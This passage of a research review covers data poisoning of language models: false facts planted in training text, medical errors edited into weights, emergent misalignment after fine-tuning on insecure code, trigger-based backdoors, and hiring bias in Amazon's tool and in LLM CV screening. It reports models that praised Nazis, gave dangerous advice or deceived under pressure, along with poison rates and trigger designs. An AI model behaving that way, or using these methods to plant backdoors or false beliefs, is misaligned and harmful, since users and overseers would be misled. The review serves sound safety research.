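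Large models have the advantage here, whereas Bowen and colleagues found that larger models often learned more from the same poison. The results may differ because Bowen and colleagues taught models new behaviours, while Peng and colleagues contradicted facts, which a larger model has probably learned more firmly beforehand.

#### Damage to related topics

False details about one famous topic also caused errors about its neighbours. When poison about Nvidia alone had raised errors about Nvidia by about 42 points, errors about its competitor AMD had risen by about 15. Across the ten fields, errors about famous neighbours rose about four times as much as errors about unrelated topics. Poisoning an obscure topic affected its neighbours less. Errors about them rose by less than 7.5 points, even when errors about the poisoned topic had risen by about 65.

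Peng and colleagues found that poisoning two neighbouring famous topics together, in equal parts, raised errors by 26.1% more than poisoning one alone. They found no such increase for obscure topics. They attribute both results to association. Famous companies often appear in the same texts, so a model may come to represent them in similar ways. This explanation fits the gradient account, but they did not measure gradients or activations.

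### Do rare or common facts change more?

Churina and colleagues report an apparently opposite result, in which false statements shifted concrete, common facts more than specialised or time-specific ones. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

The two studies' facts are not comparable. Churina and colleagues chose only well-established facts, so even their specialised ones are probably more common in pretraining text than a detail about Lattice Semiconductor. Peng and colleagues measured how famous the topic was, and a famous company can have obscure details.

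The studies also used different measures, since Peng and colleagues counted wrong answers, while Churina and colleagues measured the difference in log-probability between the true and the false answer. The gap term in Ren's formula shows how the two measures can disagree. Suppose a model gives the true answer to a well-known question a probability of 95% and the false answer 1%. If training changed the score of each answer independently, a step on the false statement would reduce the true answer's lead in log-probability in proportion to (1 − 0.01) + 0.95, or 1.94. For a little-known question with probabilities of 30% and 10%, the figure is (1 − 0.10) + 0.30, or 1.20. The lead on the well-known question shrinks faster, but it starts at 4.6 instead of 1.1, so the answer to the little-known question changes first.

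A larger initial lead could explain a larger shift in common facts, but not the more negative scores that Churina and colleagues report for them. These scores mean that the models favoured the false answers more strongly.

Their evidence is also thin. They give no measure of how common each fact is, and support the claim with a table of the "best" and "worst" questions in each training run. The question about the fastest animal is regularly among the best, and the one about the hockey puck is often among the worst. Both facts are concrete and common, so one of them contradicts the claim, whichever end of the table marks the larger shifts.

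The result from Peng and colleagues is better supported. They compared matched topics, repeated each test ten times and found a significant difference. They also subtracted the initial error rate, which probably makes the effect look smaller, because a model that already makes more mistakes on obscure topics has less room to get worse. The result fits Slocum and colleagues' work, in which false facts were easier to plant when the model already considered them fairly probable. But Peng and colleagues had no control model fine-tuned on truthful text, so some of the extra errors may come from fine-tuning that disturbed weakly learned facts whatever the text said.

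The evidence suggests that rare facts are easier to corrupt, at least in fine-tuning. To test this decisively, researchers could count the true statements about each fact in an open pretraining set, then add the same fixed number of false statements about each one.

### Why editing weights is different from poisoning data

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted single medical errors into a model by changing about 1.1% of its weights, all in one layer (*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*). They tested 1,025 false statements, such as that insulin treats low blood sugar. The changes made the false answers much more probable, even when the questions were reworded, and also affected longer texts. For instance, after they inserted the claim that aspirin treats cancer, the model wrote more often about genes, cells and chemotherapy.

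The model's perplexity did not change, but perplexity is too coarse a measure to show that the damage was confined to the chosen fact.

The 1.1% is the share of the weights the attacker changed, not a poison rate, so it doesn't show how much false text would produce the same error. Han and colleagues calculated the change from a formula that links one input of the layer to a new output. An attacker who does this needs access to the weights and must then persuade others to use the altered model. Someone who poisons data controls only some of the text, and the developer's training procedure determines which weights change. The false text must also change the model's answer despite the true text in the training data, and that change must last through any later training, whereas an edit takes effect at once.

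Editing a model can be more precise than poisoning its training data. Han and colleagues compared their editing method with fine-tuning on the same false statements, which they regard as closer to data poisoning. The edits planted the errors more reliably and disturbed unrelated answers less. Their results show that a model can hold a single medical error without obvious general damage, but poisoned text would probably introduce that error less precisely than the edits did.

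## When does damage spread beyond the questions that were targeted?

A false fact can distort answers and decisions that depend on it, and training on bad answers in one narrow subject can change how a model behaves on many others. In experiments, false facts affected decisions much less often than they changed answers to direct questions. Broad changes in behaviour were sometimes severe, but they usually appeared only when bad examples made up a large share of the training data or the prompt resembled those examples.

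### From a false capital to a wrong decision

Peng and colleagues' poisoned data about Nvidia also caused errors about AMD, and Alber and colleagues' models wrote harmful text about medical concepts the attack hadn't targeted. Both groups tested what models write about neighbouring subjects, whereas Tian and Rizoiu tested what happens when a decision depends on the altered fact.

The researchers invented a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight city cards, including a country's true capital and the false one from the poisoned training text. A simple program picks a card using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. The correct answers for any two cards differ on four of the seven questions. The program picks the card whose correct answers best match the model's, so a single wrong answer never changes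 the result. Because this rule is fixed, the program can pick a different card on the same board only if the model's answers differ.

The researchers trained eight models on short statements about capitals. For the two smallest, the training text contained 465 true statements about each of 43 countries. For each of 11 of those countries, the poisoned model also trained on 1,000 statements naming a false capital, while its matched control trained on 1,000 extra true ones. The false statements made up about 35% of the poisoned model's training tokens, a very large share. None of the training text mentioned the game.

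| Model (billions of weights) | False capital preferred on direct questions | False card chosen, control → poisoned | Correct card chosen, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
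| Llama 3.1 (8) | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear (48) | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The poisoned models preferred the false capital on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Most of this gap arises before the program makes its choice. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one. On a single such question, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42% of boards, compared with about 28% for clean models. If the four answers were independent, at least three would favour the false side on about 21% of boards for the poisoned model and 7% for the clean ones. These figures almost match the game results, though the calculation ignores ties and the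 other six cards. The model had learned to complete a sentence with the false capital, but this only partly carried over when a question about the same fact was worded differently.

Accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, and in most of the models this drop was larger than the rise in choices of the false card. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but its choices of the false card rose by only 10.3 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the closest overall match can be a third city, so an error that looks unrelated to the poisoned data can still come from it.

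### Facts that pass a direct test

Poisoning also changed some decisions in cases where the model still answered the direct question correctly. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the experiment in the two smallest models with 500 false statements per country, close to the 465 true ones. Each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which poisoning changed the choice from the true card to the false one, and in the next smallest, for 12 of 18. Two clean models of the smallest size differed in this way on only three boards, and two of the next size on one or two.

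The direct test records only which capital the model rates as more likely. The smallest model still passed in these cases, but the true capital's average lead shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

A false fact can also spread to another answer if the model states the false fact first. One poisoned model correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso when asked only for the currency. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the euro. Across 231 questions of this type, three poisoned models gave an answer that fitted the false capital 63 times when they named the capital first, but only once when they didn't. Only four of the questions passed the researchers' strict checks that the model had the other facts it needed, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

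Models could still play the game badly after relearning the true answers. In another experiment, false statements replaced the true ones, and the researchers then trained the poisoned models on the true capitals. The models again preferred the true capital on at least 96.4% of direct questions, but they chose the correct card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below chance. Clean models given the same extra training scored 88.4%. The poisoned models also failed on questions that put the true and false capitals in the same group, where believing the false one would not change the answer. When the original poisoning had left the true statements in place, the models kept most of their game accuracy.

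### Broad losses that truthful training also causes

The poisoned models' MMLU scores fell in most subjects, but comparison with their truthful controls showed that most of the drop came from the extra training. The model trained on a false capital of Spain lost accuracy in 49 of the 57 subjects. The model trained on a false location for the spleen lost accuracy in 56, and its overall score fell by eight points.

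Narrow, repetitive training probably made the models forget things, whether or not the statements in it were true. Scores fell most in abstract algebra, anatomy, elementary mathematics and college mathematics, by at least ten points each in both models, even though a false capital and a false organ position have little to do with each other or with algebra. The two poisoned models and their two truthful controls also all failed on the same 440 questions that the original model had answered correctly.

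### The bushfire story that outlived its number

Real misinformation usually comes as a story with several parts. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

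The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from these posts, mixed into ordinary text so that they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained one control model on corrected versions of the posts and another on neutral text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and short news briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts for each of three training runs.

In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the false posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson, compared with three answers after training on the corrected posts and one after neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and they produced 13 of the 15 false claims. Only seven of the 15 claims gave the original number, 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims.

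To find out which part of the posts the model learned the story from, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately.

| Wording in training | Number in training | Answers that claimed arson arrests | Answers that gave 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
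| Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The models learned the story from the word "arrested", even when the passages gave the correct number.

Later in training, the models also gave the exact number less often, but it still affected decisions. The researchers asked models trained on the original posts how many people police had charged, then checked each of the 48 replies against two cutoffs, 50 and 100. The true figure, 24, is below both. From an early to a late copy of the models, replies of 183 fell from 22 to three, but wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Most of the early replies of 183 had become 133, which is still above both cutoffs. The posts did not cause all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong results. Models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48.

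This evidence comes from one story in one small model, and the three runs varied widely, with two, five and eight false claims in 12 answers. But the poison rate was much lower than in the capital game, and the false claim appeared in open-ended writing that nobody had steered towards it.

### What makes a false fact carry further

Slocum and colleagues found much wider effects when they trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that described a world in which a false fact was true. In one case, the documents said that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then set tasks that depended on the fact without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. The models generally used the false temperature in their work and in their reasoning. Training on a false law of gravity changed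 a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. False facts that contradicted basic knowledge had less effect on practical tasks.

The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on indirect tasks. This may partly explain the weak effect in the capital game, where every statement followed one of five sentence patterns. A model can learn to complete five patterns without changing much else, but news reports, textbooks and manuals about the same false fact link it to many other subjects. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't prove this.

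Heavy training on one subject can also make a model bring it up where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues found that their models sometimes mentioned the planted fact when answering questions only distantly related to it. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made this less common. Starting every planted document with the same marker also reduced it, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after that marker.

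### Narrow training that changes conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's assistant model GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that its behaviour changed on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users want. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that had a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the reply didn't mention it.

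Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a paper on what AI models say about themselves, reports that the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in two controls, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The effect therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it, and not just on the insecure code or the extra training on code. Dubiński and colleagues later found an exception to the second result. After training on the teaching examples, GPT-4.1, a later model, also gave misaligned answers when the test prompt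 said that the task was for education.

Other teams have reproduced the effect widely. Wang and colleagues produced it with wrong advice on health, law, cars and five other subjects, while correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

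### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into separate patterns, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning and picked 1,000 patterns, out of 2.1 million, that had become more active. They then added each pattern to the original model's activity, or subtracted it from a misaligned model's, and checked how the answers changed.

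The pattern with the strongest effect, called the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Several other influential patterns were related to sarcasm.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more probable, which lowers the training loss, but the same character also behaves badly in other contexts.

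A simplified calculation shows how this could work and why the teaching examples did less harm. Suppose the odds that the writer is a malicious character rather than a helpful one start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely to slip in a security flaw. One example with a flaw raises the odds to 10 to 99, and a second raises them to 100 to 99, or about even. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful character would write it too, so the odds barely move. Shifting a real model takes far more examples, because each training step changes its weights only slightly.

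Costa and Vicente (2026) offer another explanation in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, arguing that harmful fine-tuning damages the representations that keep characters distinct. When they asked misaligned models to play different roles and fill in questionnaires, the answers were more extreme and less consistent than those of models trained on harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so the results can't yet show which explanation is better.

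A model can learn bad behaviour in one subject alone, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't tend to produce that result. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that learning to behave badly in general was more stable and more efficient than learning to do so in one subject. To confine the bad behaviour, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers in other subjects, as they explain in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but behaved normally on other questions. This fits the gradient account, since the penalty counteracts the side effects of each training step.

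### How large a share of bad examples does it take?

Several teams have mixed bad examples with good ones to find the threshold at which damage spreads. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones on the same subject, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, added wrong medical answers to a standard set of instructions, then tested whether the model, under pressure to lie, would contradict what it had said in a neutral setting.

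| Bad examples | Mixed with | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers at 25% bad examples |
| Insecure code | Secure code | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | Mild misalignment at 75% |
| Insecure code | Ordinary conversations | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | Under 0.4% misaligned answers, even at 90% |
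| Insecure code | Ordinary conversations | GPT-4o, answers formatted as Python code | 22.3% misaligned answers at 20%, 25.0% at 90% |
| Wrong medical answers | Ordinary instructions | Qwen2.5 7B, honesty under pressure | Honesty score 25% lower at 1% |
| Wrong medical answers | Ordinary instructions | Llama 3.1 8B, honesty under pressure | Honesty score 8% lower at 1% |

No single percentage describes these results. The lowest figure, 1%, comes from a test of honesty under pressure, and dishonesty under pressure is a much milder failing than praising Nazis. Hu and colleagues also report that clear deception needed 2% bad data in Qwen but about 30% in Llama. Both thresholds are uncertain. Qwen's deception rate at 2% bad data was 22.8%, barely above the untouched model's 21.7%, though further above the 18.9% of a control trained only on ordinary instructions. Llama's rate rose to 30.6% at 30%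 bad data but fell to 26.7% at 50%, about the same as in the untouched model.

A model's internal activity can change before its behaviour does. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona pattern was clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

The threshold also depends on how researchers measure misalignment. Studies disagree on whether mixing in harmless data prevents misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or cutoff.

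### When good examples confine the damage

Mixing safe examples into the training data can teach a model to misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Similarly, asking the insecure-code models in the table to format their answers as code brought the bad behaviour back.

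A deliberate trigger has the same effect. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a model with 14 billion weights trained on harmful medical answers to prompts that all contained a trigger. The model gave misaligned answers at most 0.5% of the time without the trigger and 18.5% to 22.8% of the time with it. The proportion of harmless data made little difference.

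In some cases, adding good examples strengthens the planted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples that gave obsolete American bird names to a user called Michael. After 600 such examples, at most 10% of the answers to Michael's unrelated questions sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples that gave modern bird names to other users raised the figure to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B. The figure stayed low for users with other names.

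They argue that the bad examples alone don't determine what the odd behaviour depends on. Suppose its strength is *a* when the prompt asks for a bird, plus *b* when the user is Michael. Every bad example has both features, so the model can fit them all with any *a* and *b* that add up to 1. Training tends to make *a* large and *b* small, which leaves Michael's other questions almost unaffected. But if the training data also includes modern names given to other users who ask for a bird, *a* must be near 0 and *b* near 1. The model then shows the behaviour on every prompt from Michael.

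Unrelated clean text usually has little effect on a backdoor, as the earlier finding suggests, but clean examples of the same task can make the trigger stand out. Fewer prompts then bring out the behaviour, and it can become stronger on those that do. Predicting how far the damage spreads therefore requires knowing what the clean data contains as well as the share of bad data.

### Documents and assistant answers

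The strongest evidence for broad changes in behaviour comes from post-training, when a model learns how to answer as an assistant. Fine-tuning on bad answers can cause these changes, and so can reinforcement learning that rewards them. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, it became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

Bad text seems less likely to cause damage that spreads when it takes the form of ordinary documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind misaligned behaviour. The search turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on instructions and answers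 made from the same content did. Well-behaved authors normally write about villains too, so a story about a villain is weaker evidence of an assistant's character than a villainous answer to a user's question.

This makes it doubtful that a few villain stories in pretraining data would make an assistant behave badly. But the experiment used fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what a large amount of such text would do over a full pretraining run. False facts in documents can still affect the answers that depend on them, as the bushfire posts did.

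### Can harmless errors change a model's conduct?

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless wrong answers can cause misalignment, as training on insecure code or harmful medical advice can. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In trivia, a mild error might place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extreme one might say it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. For models trained on wrong mathematics answers, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme.

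They attribute this to a conflict between what the model writes and what it represents as true. After training, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the true answers a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. An assistant that states what it represents as false behaves like a liar, and that may strengthen other traits of a dishonest character. A simpler explanation is that the extreme answers were absurd, which may suggest a joker or a troll whether or not the model still represents the truth.

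By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their grader excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then trained models on single false facts about recent events, using two datasets for each fact. They generated the first by telling a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to the model a coherent world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training, leaving only questions and answers. The second dataset caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and the models trained on it came closer to treating the false fact as true. Across the facts, models that still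 favoured the truth more strongly internally tended to be more misaligned. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between levels of wrongness because both datasets contained the same false claim, although they also differed in wording.

A coherent false story may therefore help a false fact spread to related tasks while making general misbehaviour less likely. Slocum and colleagues found the first effect across many related tasks when they trained models on varied, consistent documents, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found the second when they trained models on a coherent account. The two teams used different models, facts and training formats, so testing this idea would require measuring both effects in the same models.

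## What does Amazon's recruiting tool show about bias in one part of a model?

Amazon's recruiting tool shows how a model can learn to mark down one group of people from records that contain no false statements. It is weaker evidence that corruption can stay localised, because the tool reportedly made poor recommendations in general.

### What Reuters reported

The main account of the tool is Dastin's Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). Amazon began the work in 2014 and set up a team in Edinburgh. One person familiar with the project said the company wanted a program that would take 100 CVs and pick the best five. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past applicants' CVs. The tool rated each candidate from one to five stars.

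Amazon's models were trained on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to CVs with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. Skills that most applicants shared, such as writing code, had little effect. Verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured", raised a candidate's score.

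Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had identified. The sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The account of the tool's faults comes from unnamed sources, and only one of them described the effect of the verbs. Dastin does not say how large the penalties were or how many candidates were affected.

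### How past selections turn a word into a penalty

Dastin doesn't say what outcome Amazon trained the models to predict, and later writers describe it differently. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, say that the tool learned from past hiring decisions that men were more likely to be hired. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes software that looked for CVs resembling those of Amazon's existing engineers. A mostly male record would affect these two kinds of tool differently.

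Suppose a company has 1,000 old CVs, 900 from men and 100 from women, and its recruiters chose 20% of the men but only 10% of the women. The word "women's" appears on 40 of the women's CVs and on none of the men's. If recruiters chose women with and without the word at the same rate, they chose four of those 40 candidates (10%) and 186 of the other 960 (19.4%). A simple model that predicts selection from this one word gives it a weight equal to the difference in log-odds:

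ln(4/36) − ln(186/774) ≈ −0.77.

Adding the word to a new CV then multiplies its predicted odds of selection by e^−0.77, or about 0.46, even if the model is never told which applicants are women.

If the recruiters had also chosen 20% of the women, the weight would be zero, even though nine in ten applicants were men. So a model that predicts selection learns this penalty from unequal selection rates, not from the shortage of women. But a model that scores CVs by their similarity to those of past recruits can learn the penalty from the shortage alone. Even with equal selection rates, "women's" would appear on only eight of the 200 successful CVs, so the word would make a new CV look less typical.

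More data from the same source would not help here, although it can help against a planted false fact. With ten times as many CVs and the same selection rates, the model would learn the same penalty more reliably.

### Why deleting words leaves the signal in place

Other words can carry the same information as a deleted one. In the example, suppose "volunteered" appears on 60% of the women's CVs and 10% of the men's. In that case, recruiters chose 16% of the candidates who used it and 19.5% of those who didn't. If the company deletes "women's" and retrains the model on "volunteered" alone, that word gets a weight of about −0.24.

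Several weak signals can together identify a woman's CV almost as well as an explicit statement. In the example, the odds that a CV belongs to a woman start at 1 to 9. The word "volunteered" is six times as common on women's CVs, so its presence raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A second word with the same ratio raises the probability to 80% and a third to 96%, provided the words occur independently among women and among men.

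Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much of this signal real CVs contain. From 709,000 CVs sent to eight American IT firms, they matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar experience, education and skills. They trained classifiers to tell the men's CVs from the women's, and removed more and more of the text. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man's CV as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's CV. Guessing gives 0.5.

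| Removed from the CVs | Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words such as "salesman", and hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model for long documents | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.72 |
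| Also the 40,000 most revealing terms | BigBird | 0.54 |

The terms that most strongly indicated a woman's CV included "wellesley", the name of a women's college, and the verbs "volunteered" and "organized". Neither "executed" nor "captured" was among the 20 verbs that most strongly indicated a man's CV, so an editor working from Amazon's list would have missed the strongest signals of gender in these CVs.

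The last three rows probably understate the problem because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain BigBird after removing the terms. A retrained model could have learned to use the remaining words.

They also trained a model to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could remove enough text to lower the AUC for gender to about 0.7 without making this model less accurate, but further deletions reduced its accuracy. Some of the words that revealed gender evidently also helped to predict callbacks. But if the recruiters were biased, the model may have lost accuracy partly because it was copying their bias less closely.

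Even a seemingly neutral synonym can reveal gender. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from 30 real applicant profiles, pairing each profile with 40 names. They removed the names and merged masculine and feminine forms of job titles. A classifier based on word frequencies could still distinguish CVs written for male names from those written for female names, with an AUC of 0.900 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The gender-neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) was more common on CVs written for women, while GPT-4o-mini used the gendered terms *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* more often on CVs written for men. Leininger and colleagues stress that being able to recover gender from a CV is not itself discrimination, which depends on how a screening system uses that signal.

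### Was the damage localised?

The known penalties support calling Amazon's case localised. They were attached to particular terms, and the reported gender bias concerned technical posts.

But Dastin's sources also said the tool often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. They blamed problems with the underlying data. By this account, the tool's problems went beyond its treatment of one group of applicants. One possible cause is that many of the 50,000 terms appeared on too few CVs for the models to learn reliable weights. In the worked example, where 40 CVs contain "women's", chance alone would often give the word a weight of about 0.4 in either direction, even with equal selection rates.

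Nearly random scores can still contain a systematic penalty. Suppose scores vary for reasons unrelated to merit, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one star, and the word "women's" lowers a score by 0.3 stars. The penalty is hard to see on any one CV. But if the tool picks the top five of every 100 candidates, a candidate whose CV contains the word has about a 2.6% chance of being picked, down from 5%.

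The gender bias also came from words spread across the vocabulary, not just a few rare terms. It mainly harmed women, but verbs such as "executed" can appear on anyone's CV, so a man who described his work in other words could lose out too.

Dastin reports no test against a matched control, such as the same models trained on a record in which equally qualified men and women were equally successful. Without that comparison, nobody can say how far the damage was confined to women's applications.

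The case is also a poor guide to how much bad data a large language model can tolerate. Amazon's models scored CVs by the terms in them and were not large language models. Nobody poisoned their data, and the skew affected most of a ten-year record, so the case provides no evidence about the effect of small amounts of poisoned data.

### How researchers test language models that screen CVs

Employers can now ask a general language model to judge CVs without training it on their own hiring records. To test such a model for bias, researchers give it CVs that differ only in clues to gender or ethnicity and compare the results. These audits measure bias directly, but they usually can't trace it to particular training data.

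Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on CVs without names. They wrote one neutral CV for each of 100 real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of it by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. For example, a man's version might mention building custom PCs and a woman's might mention baking pastries. The qualifications stayed the same, so a model that ignored these details would give all 41 CVs for a job the same score.

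The models scored each CV from 1 to 100. The researchers recorded how often a CV from each of the eight groups got the top score for a job, and ranked the groups by this rate. In all four ethnic groups, men ranked higher than women, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. Ethnicity made a larger difference, with Chinese and Caucasian groups generally ranking above Indian and Malay ones. Averaged over the models, the top-score rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points. The gap was 7.2 points when the models had to explain their scores, though the effect of this varied between models.

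Tan and colleagues also showed how weak signals of gender add up. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to infer each candidate's gender and measured its success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It scored 0.47 when the CV listed only languages. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, then volunteering raised it to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

Some of these details could be relevant to a job, since a robotics club may suggest technical interest, but the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. The added details were deliberately stereotyped, so the results measure how models respond to strong cues, not how often they discriminate in practice.

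An audit that varied candidates' names found mostly the opposite bias, in favour of women. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 13 models whether to call back candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of profiles with the same education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called men back 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and the other two showed no significant gap.

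Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. They did not test this, and their panel includes only one model from 2023. If they are right, post-training may have changed how models respond to names without removing their response to hobbies, which would reconcile the two audits. But the audits also covered different countries and jobs, and used different scoring methods.

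*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of names and wording in one experiment. The researchers took 300 CVs and combined a man's or woman's name, title and pronouns with descriptions stereotypically associated with men, such as "decisive", or with women, such as "empathetic". Four models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.9%. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four, by 1.2% to 2.0%. The effect of wording resembles the reported effect of "executed" and "captured", although some of the descriptions, such as "technical lead", could also indicate a candidate's experience.

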